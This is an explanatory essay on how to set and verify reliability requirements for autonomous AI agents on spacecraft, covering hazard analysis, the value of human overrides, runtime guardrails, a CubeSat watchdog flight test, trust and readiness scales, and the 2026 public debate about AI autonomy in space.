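The practical argument for designing to operators' expectations is that operators won't use an agent they reject, however reliable it is. In research that Hobbs and colleagues cite, frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical warning systems. But people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. Operators' expectations can also be too vague to design to. If operators say they will reject anything below "99%" reliability, someone must still specify whether the figure applies to decisions, days or missions, and that choice largely determines the requirement.

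### Setting the number from the hazard

The rival view is that the reliability requirement should come from hazard analysis. Engineers set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm over a whole mission. They then calculate the error rate they can permit the agent, based on how many times it could cause that harm and how well safeguards would prevent it.

One of Anderson's respondents answered the survey more as an engineer than as a crew member, because the questions seemed to be about design rather than operations. The respondent compared the AI with ordinary flight hardware and software using failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.

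Hazard analysis produces a figure with units that doesn't depend on who is in the crew. But it covers only the hazards that somebody thought of, and another respondent doubted that anyone could fully anticipate what the first people to travel to Mars will encounter. The limit on harm is also a judgement about acceptable risk, so the disagreement over values remains but comes earlier in the process.

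It also depends on facts about operators, such as how often they would notice a wrong action and how quickly they could reverse it. An engineer who guesses these facts may be as badly calibrated as an astronaut who guesses an error rate.

### "Better than a human"

Engineers could instead require an agent to outperform the people who would otherwise do the job. One surveyed astronaut preferred such an agent to one that could explain every decision. This standard usefully compares real alternatives. If a crew would misdiagnose 10% of faults and an agent would misdiagnose 5%, rejecting the agent because it is imperfect would double the misdiagnoses.

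Human performance is a difficult benchmark because it varies so much. The nuclear industry estimates that a person's chance of a wrong diagnosis rises from 1% in good conditions to 50% under extreme stress with barely enough time. An agent that was wrong 49% of the time would outperform the stressed person, but nobody should certify it for life support. Comparing an agent with a person can show which is better, but not whether either is good enough. The comparison is therefore more useful to a crew already in an emergency than to an authority deciding whether to certify an agent for flight.

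Counting errors can also make the more dangerous option look safer. Suppose a person makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks, each with a 1% chance of serious harm, while an agent makes five, each with a 10% chance. The agent makes half as many errors but causes serious harm five times as often on average.

Measuring the difference between human and agent error rates would take a lot of astronauts' time. If people err on 1% of tasks and an agent on 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The human trials would have to reproduce the fatigue and time pressure of a real mission, or they would understate how often people err.

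Some people will want agents to do more than narrowly outperform humans. Hobbs and colleagues point out that older ways of rating technology assumed a human controller, who has values, ethics and an understanding of context that engineers do not build into an automated one. That difference is a reason to examine what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, but it doesn't justify requiring the agent to be a particular number of times more reliable than a human.

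### Dividing the decisions

A more workable arrangement is to set the permitted rate of harmful errors by hazard analysis and to base the agent's authority, explanations and acceptance tests on operators' expectations. Operators would decide which actions need their approval, what they must know before giving it, and what they must see the agent do before they rely on it. The operators in the interviews and surveys had the most to say about these subjects.

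Hobbs and colleagues suggest that designers offer several modes with different safety margins, so that an operator who has little propellant to spare, or who tolerates little risk, can choose a suitable one. Different missions could then use the same agent.

The two sets of decisions still affect each other. If operators insist on approving every command, they may catch some of the agent's errors, so analysts can allow the agent to make more of them. But if approval takes too long, the delay may cause harm. Analysts therefore need to know how much human control reduces or adds to the risk in practice.

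### What an override is worth

Suppose that p is the probability that an agent makes an error on a demand that would cause harm if nobody corrected it. Let d be the probability that a person detects such an error, and r the probability that they correct it in time once they have detected it. Then

harm per demand = p × (1 − d × r)

The product d × r is the share of harmful errors that the override stops. If a person detects 90% of the errors and corrects 90% of those in time, the override stops 81% of all harmful errors, and the remaining harm is 19% of p. If r is zero, the person corrects no errors in time, and the harm equals p regardless of how many they detect.

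This is the situation when controllers on Earth supervise a spacecraft that has an urgent fault near Mars. If the agent makes a mistake that becomes fatal within 20 minutes, controllers 22 light-minutes away will not know about it in time. A working override would satisfy the astronauts who wanted one in every case, but it would not make the spacecraft any safer in this emergency.

Limited contact time is an obstacle as well as distance. Halliwell explains in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* that a satellite in low Earth orbit is in contact with a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Suppose the satellite has ten minutes of contact in each 90-minute orbit, and a fault at a random moment needs correction within five minutes. Even if controllers respond instantly, they can help only if the fault occurs during the contact or in the five minutes before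 it. That is 15 minutes out of 90, so r is at most one in six.

A crew on board has no such delay, but may detect a smaller share of the agent's errors as the agent improves, because people check reliable automation less. Suppose engineers cut an agent's harmful errors from 1% of demands to 0.1%, and the crew's detection rate then falls from 90% to 50%. If the crew corrects every error it detects, uncorrected harmful errors fall only by half, from 0.1% of demands to 0.05%, although the agent makes a tenth as many errors as before.

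The formula also leaves out the harm people do when they override a correct action. If an agent errs harmfully on one demand in 1,000, and its operator wrongly and harmfully overrides it on one in 500, the crew would be safer without the override, even if the operator caught every agent error. A test of an override should therefore include cases in which the agent is right but looks wrong.

### A scrubber-repair agent

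An example with made-up figures shows the effect on a requirement. Suppose an agent looks after a spacecraft's carbon dioxide scrubber and faces 200 demands during a mission, such as diagnosing a fault or choosing a repair. Engineers allow a total probability of 0.001 that its errors will harm the crew. If that limit is shared equally among the demands, the probability of harm on each one can be at most 0.001 / 200 = 0.000005, or 0.0005%.

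If nothing checks the agent, 0.0005% is also its maximum allowed rate of harmful errors. If independent checks stop 99.9% of these errors, the agent may make them 1,000 times as often, on 0.5% of demands.

| Harmful errors that the checks stop | Highest permitted rate of harmful errors | Error-free tests needed to support that rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005% | About 600,000 |
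| 57% | 0.0012% | About 257,000 |
| 90% | 0.005% | About 60,000 |
| 99% | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 598 |

If the agent is right on 99% of demands and all its errors are harmful, the probability of harm over the mission is about 0.002 with the best checks in the table. That is twice the limit, so the agent would pass if half of its errors were harmless. Without checks, the same agent has an 87% chance of making at least one harmful error during the mission.

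The 57% in the second row is the share of students with an automated aid who caught its wrong diagnosis in the AutoCAMS experiment. If a crew did no better, but always corrected in time the errors it caught, the agent's allowable error rate would be only about 2.3 times what it would be with no checks. Trained astronauts may well do better, but to stop 99.9% of harmful errors they would have to detect at least 99.9% of them and correct almost every one in time, which a person is unlikely to manage alone.

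Several modest checks could together stop 99.9% of harmful errors. For example, a carbon dioxide sensor, an interlock on the valves and an astronaut's approval would do so if each stopped 90% and they failed independently, because all three would miss only one error in 1,000 (0.1³). But if all three relied on the same faulty reading that misled the agent, they could all miss the same error. If that happened with 1% of the agent's harmful errors, the checks could stop at most 99% of them, and the agent's allowance would drop to at most 0.05%. Engineers would also have to test the checks, since the last column of the table covers only the agent.

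### Checks that work without a person

Runtime assurance can stop an error before a person could react, but its monitor must first detect the unsafe command. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues describe two ways to detect such commands.

The monitor can directly check any limit that engineers can write as an inequality, such as a minimum angle between a camera and the Sun. For other limits, it can project the vehicle's motion forward and check whether the vehicle would stay within them.

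The system can then intervene by switching or by filtering. A switching system hands control to a backup. The backup might only make the spacecraft safe, for example by turning its solar panels to the Sun and contacting Earth, or it might be a simpler controller that can complete the mission. A filtering system calculates the permitted command closest to the one the agent chose. It can enforce several limits at once and interferes less with the agent's work, whereas a switching system usually covers one or a few limits and tends to step in earlier than necessary.

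Filtering requires access to low-level commands such as thrust. Different companies may build different layers of a spacecraft's control system, and a guardrail with access only to the waypoints an agent steers towards can't directly limit torque or velocity. An operator who wants that protection may therefore need to require low-level access in the contract, long before anyone tests the agent.

In the override formula, a guardrail can have an r close to 1 because it acts before the command takes effect. Its d is limited because it detects only violations of the limits it monitors, and only if its sensors are right. A guardrail on the scrubber could stop an agent from closing a valve that the crew needs open. It wouldn't detect the mistake if the agent stayed within every limit but replaced a healthy part instead of the broken one.

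### A watchdog on a small satellite

Operators don't trust autonomous agents enough to allow much testing in space, but the agents need more testing before operators can trust them. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues call this problem the "trust gap". To help close it, they tested a performance watchdog, which estimates how well an agent is about to perform, on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units.

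The agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation. It had to keep a sensor pointed in a chosen direction without letting the sensor point within 45 degrees of the Sun. The agent set the direction of each turn, and the satellite's ordinary control system carried out the turn.

The team's tests grew more realistic in stages:

1. They ran thousands of simulations with textbook equations of motion, including searches for conditions that would make the agent fail. They then used a more detailed model of the satellite.
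2. They ran the agent on the spacecraft's processor, connected to a simulator, ten times.
3. They added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board and ran eight more tests.
4. They flew the agent on the CubeSat in low Earth orbit.

In each stage, the agent's commands changed the simulated spacecraft's motion, which changed what the agent received next. Traditional spacecraft tests often feed software a recording instead, which can show that the code runs but not how one poor decision leads to another. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the agent was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between turns.

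The flight matched the ground tests closely, with attitude errors typically below five degrees. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The comparison covers a single flight case, and they produced it after the flight by giving the simulators the satellite's actual starting conditions. That checks whether the models are accurate, but an operator wouldn't know those conditions before launch and could expect only a range of likely behaviour.

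The watchdog, called BetterNet, is a statistical model that the team fitted to simulation data. It uses activity inside the neural network to estimate the chance of meeting both requirements: pointing within 30 degrees of the target and staying at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when conditions differ from those in the simulations.

During the flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. The Sun had moved close to the target direction, so the agent correctly turned the sensor away to protect it. The watchdog had predicted a conflict between two requirements, not a malfunction. A calculation of the Sun's path might have given the same warning.

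A warning of nearly six minutes could raise both d and r for a crew on board or for controllers in contact at the time, but it wouldn't help controllers 22 light-minutes away. One correct warning also isn't enough to estimate how often the watchdog would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so the flight didn't test the watchdog in unfamiliar conditions, where operators would need it most.

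Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues leave the performance of the guardrails to future work, so the share of harmful errors that such guardrails stop in flight is still unknown. Their case for using guardrails during tests is still persuasive. If a guardrail corrects an agent near a limit instead of ending the test, engineers can collect more data in the conditions that matter most. They would have to count each correction as a failure when they assess the agent on its own, or its record would look better than it was.

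### Separate scales for readiness and trust

Space agencies commonly rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9 on a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. Hobbs and colleagues argue that one scale isn't enough for autonomy, because people are handing over authority as well as installing equipment. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, developed by a working group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, rate technical readiness and trust separately.

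| Level | Technical readiness | Trust: who finds the agent acceptable or understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea for using autonomy | The designer accepts the concept |
| 2 | First simulations on simplified models | The designer understands how it performs |
| 3 | Basic functions work in simple simulations | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | Prototype code works in a small set of scenarios | A tester does so across several conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
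| 5 | Works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator does so in a simulation |
| 6 | Flight-standard code runs on relevant hardware | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated in space or somewhere very similar | An operator does so in real operations |
| 8 | Has passed all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator does so across several conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
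| 9 | Proven in operations on several programmes | The whole community of operators does so across those conditions |

An agent can rate high on the trust scale and low on the readiness scale, which indicates overconfidence, or the reverse, which indicates underconfidence. For example, an astronaut who relied on an agent that had worked only in simple simulations would be overconfident.

The trust scale does not require an operator's judgement until level 5. By then the designers may have settled much of how the agent works, and changes will be expensive, so a team that follows only this scale could consult operators too late. Hobbs and colleagues recommend involving operators from the start, and the readiness scale calls for designers to identify users' concerns at level 2. In their example, a company is developing a neural network to dock two spacecraft. At level 3, operators say which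 settings they would like to adjust, and at level 4 they watch demonstrations.

The readiness scale also seems to contain an editing mistake. The level 7 software description repeats the wording of level 3, which specifies early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues expect further research to refine the trust scale too.

Neither scale includes an error rate. "Acceptable" performance on the trust scale could mean one error in ten or one in a million, and two operators could approve the same agent for different reasons. The levels can help a programme manager notice when trust exceeds what the evidence supports, but the manager still needs a separate reliability requirement.

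Level 9 requires every operator to accept the agent, which is hard to achieve. If each of 50 operators independently had a 98% chance of accepting an agent, the chance that all 50 would accept it would be 36%. One of Anderson's respondents objected to letting a computer make any decisions. With that person in the community, even an agent that never failed could not reach level 9 if it made its own decisions.

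### Is acceptance evidence of reliability?

Operators' acceptance of an agent is some evidence that it is reliable, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they have seen. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good, erring on one demand in 10,000, or poor, erring on one in 100. Operators watch it handle 20 demands and accept it if they see no errors. They would accept the good agent 99.8% of the time and the poor one 82% of the time. Their acceptance therefore raises the probability that the agent is good from 50% to only about 55%.

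If they watched 300 demands, acceptance would raise it to about 95%. The extra evidence comes from the additional 280 demands, which engineers could have used without asking whether anyone trusted the agent. Using both the test results and the acceptance that followed from them would count the same evidence twice.

Rejection can be more informative. In the 20-demand example, operators reject the agent only after seeing an error, which lowers the probability that it is good to about 1%. Real operators also reject agents because the displays are confusing or because they don't want the agent to have so much authority, so a certifier should find out why they objected before drawing a conclusion about reliability.

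Acceptance tests are better evidence about the operators' part of the system. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend tests with people early in development, to measure workload and situational awareness and to try out ways of passing control between person and agent. If the testers also introduced errors, they could measure d and r. An operator may call an agent understandable and still miss its mistakes, so a certifying authority would learn more from the detection rate than from the operator's opinion.

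### Building trust in stages

Operators can give an agent authority gradually, as they did with the target-selection software and the planner on Mars. Hobbs and colleagues describe a European Space Agency field trial in Chile's Atacama Desert in which the operations team began to give a rover broader tasks and more complex operations as its autonomous functions performed as expected over several days.

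For spacecraft that will fly close together, Hobbs and colleagues propose a sequence borrowed from tests of uncrewed aircraft. First, both spacecraft are simulated. Next, a real satellite manoeuvres around one simulated on the ground. Two real satellites then fly far apart, with software that treats them as close together. They might be 50 kilometres apart while practising an approach at one kilometre. They fly close together only in the last stage, so a bad manoeuvre in an earlier stage can't make them collide.

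The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to move faster, with a 2027 launch of a craft called Autonomy-1 that is meant to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). According to Футуро, a Ukrainian news site that translated the article, the company's control agent, Solo, will first run in "shadow mode" on another craft, DeepSpace-2, where it will process the craft's data and make decisions that the craft will not carry out.

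Shadow mode protects the spacecraft, but it doesn't test the agent's decisions in the way Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend. The spacecraft will follow someone else's choices, so Solo will never have to deal with the results of its own. An agent can make reasonable individual decisions and still handle a whole sequence badly. Going straight from shadow mode to a mission without commands would skip the stage in which an agent has real authority and people stand ready to take it back.

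Autonomy-1 will fly in Earth orbit, where an error puts no crew at risk, and it will send back data so engineers can study its decisions. Even so, the company's record is a reason for caution. It couldn't activate the materials-processing technology on its first spacecraft, and it lost the second after communication problems. Neither failure shows that Solo will make poor decisions, but a mission without commands also depends on the spacecraft's hardware.

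### Matching the evidence to the task

Anderson draws three proposals from the astronaut survey. Under "graded assurance", more critical tasks would require more rigorous testing. A "functional fitness assessment" would check whether an agent suits a particular task, mission phase and level of supervision. Anderson would also divide the spacecraft's functions by the consequences of failure, keeping AI under tight supervision in life support, navigation and emergencies, and trying out more advanced AI in scientific experiments.

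Official standards already grade software by the consequences of failure and the software's degree of control. The fitness assessment would also cover human supervision, because it measures how timely the explanations are and how effective the override is, as well as the agent's error rate. Anderson wants operators to show that they can understand, supervise and override an agent under time pressure. These tests would check the supervision that the survey's respondents wanted, and they could produce the values of d and r that hazard analysts need.

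The division by function is harder to defend. A scrubber repair and a response to a hull puncture both protect the crew's air, but only the repair leaves much time to correct a mistake. Tight human supervision also helps least in the fastest-developing emergencies. In those cases, designers would do better to restrict what the agent can do and add automatic checks than to rely on human approval of its actions.

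A good record in science wouldn't by itself show that an agent is reliable enough for life support either. Choosing thousands of rocks correctly is little evidence that it can diagnose a valve problem. The experience could still help engineers improve their monitoring and operators learn how such an agent tends to fail.

Anderson suggests further research on hallucinations (confident false statements by an AI model) to measure how often they occur, whether crews can detect them and what effect they have. In the dissertation's conclusion, Anderson also calls for the system to bring in a person automatically when the AI's confidence is low. That would help with doubtful answers, but the AI may have high confidence in a hallucination, so the trigger also needs evidence from outside the model.

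### The public argument in 2026

In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, published in Science News in July 2026, Tremper (2026) wrote that AI was not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep human travellers safe. Camp (2026) developed the case the following month in *Space tech*, an article in the magazine's section for investors. Camp wrote that AI models handle large amounts of data well but struggle with unprecedented events, and that human experts should remain the final decision makers.

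Unprecedented events are a serious worry because no test can sample conditions that nobody has imagined. But people also struggle with such events, and on a distant spacecraft the experts who know most about the problem may be out of reach. Agencies accept some risk in space operations, although Camp calls them a "zero-tolerance environment". A limit of zero on the chance of losing a station crew would have prevented any crew from flying, and NASA set the limit at 1 in 270.

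In an August article on Space.com, Halliwell argues for wider use of AI. A mid-sized constellation can receive dozens of collision warnings a day, and no team on the ground can watch thousands of satellites in real time. Halliwell therefore expects people to supervise AI-managed fleets, and says this is becoming the only way such systems can keep working.

This is a good argument that people can't make every decision, but it doesn't show that the agents are reliable enough to make them instead. Companies could also launch fewer satellites, an option Halliwell doesn't discuss. Halliwell is a partner at NewSpace Capital, a private equity firm that invests in growing space companies, and so has a financial interest in large constellations. AstroForge has a financial interest too, because it wants to mine asteroids with many spacecraft and directing each one by hand would be expensive. Camp's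 article presents AI with human supervision to investors as a market opportunity.

Halliwell and Tremper disagree less than the headlines suggest. Halliwell writes mainly about satellites near Earth and would still have human operators set the rules, review anomalies and step in when necessary. Tremper is concerned with AI that keeps travellers safe in unknown conditions. An agent could be ready to route internet traffic between satellites but not to repair a crew's air supply. More capable models may weaken Tremper's objection, but a certifying authority would still need to know how often a particular model errs at the task and how many of those errors other safeguards would stop.
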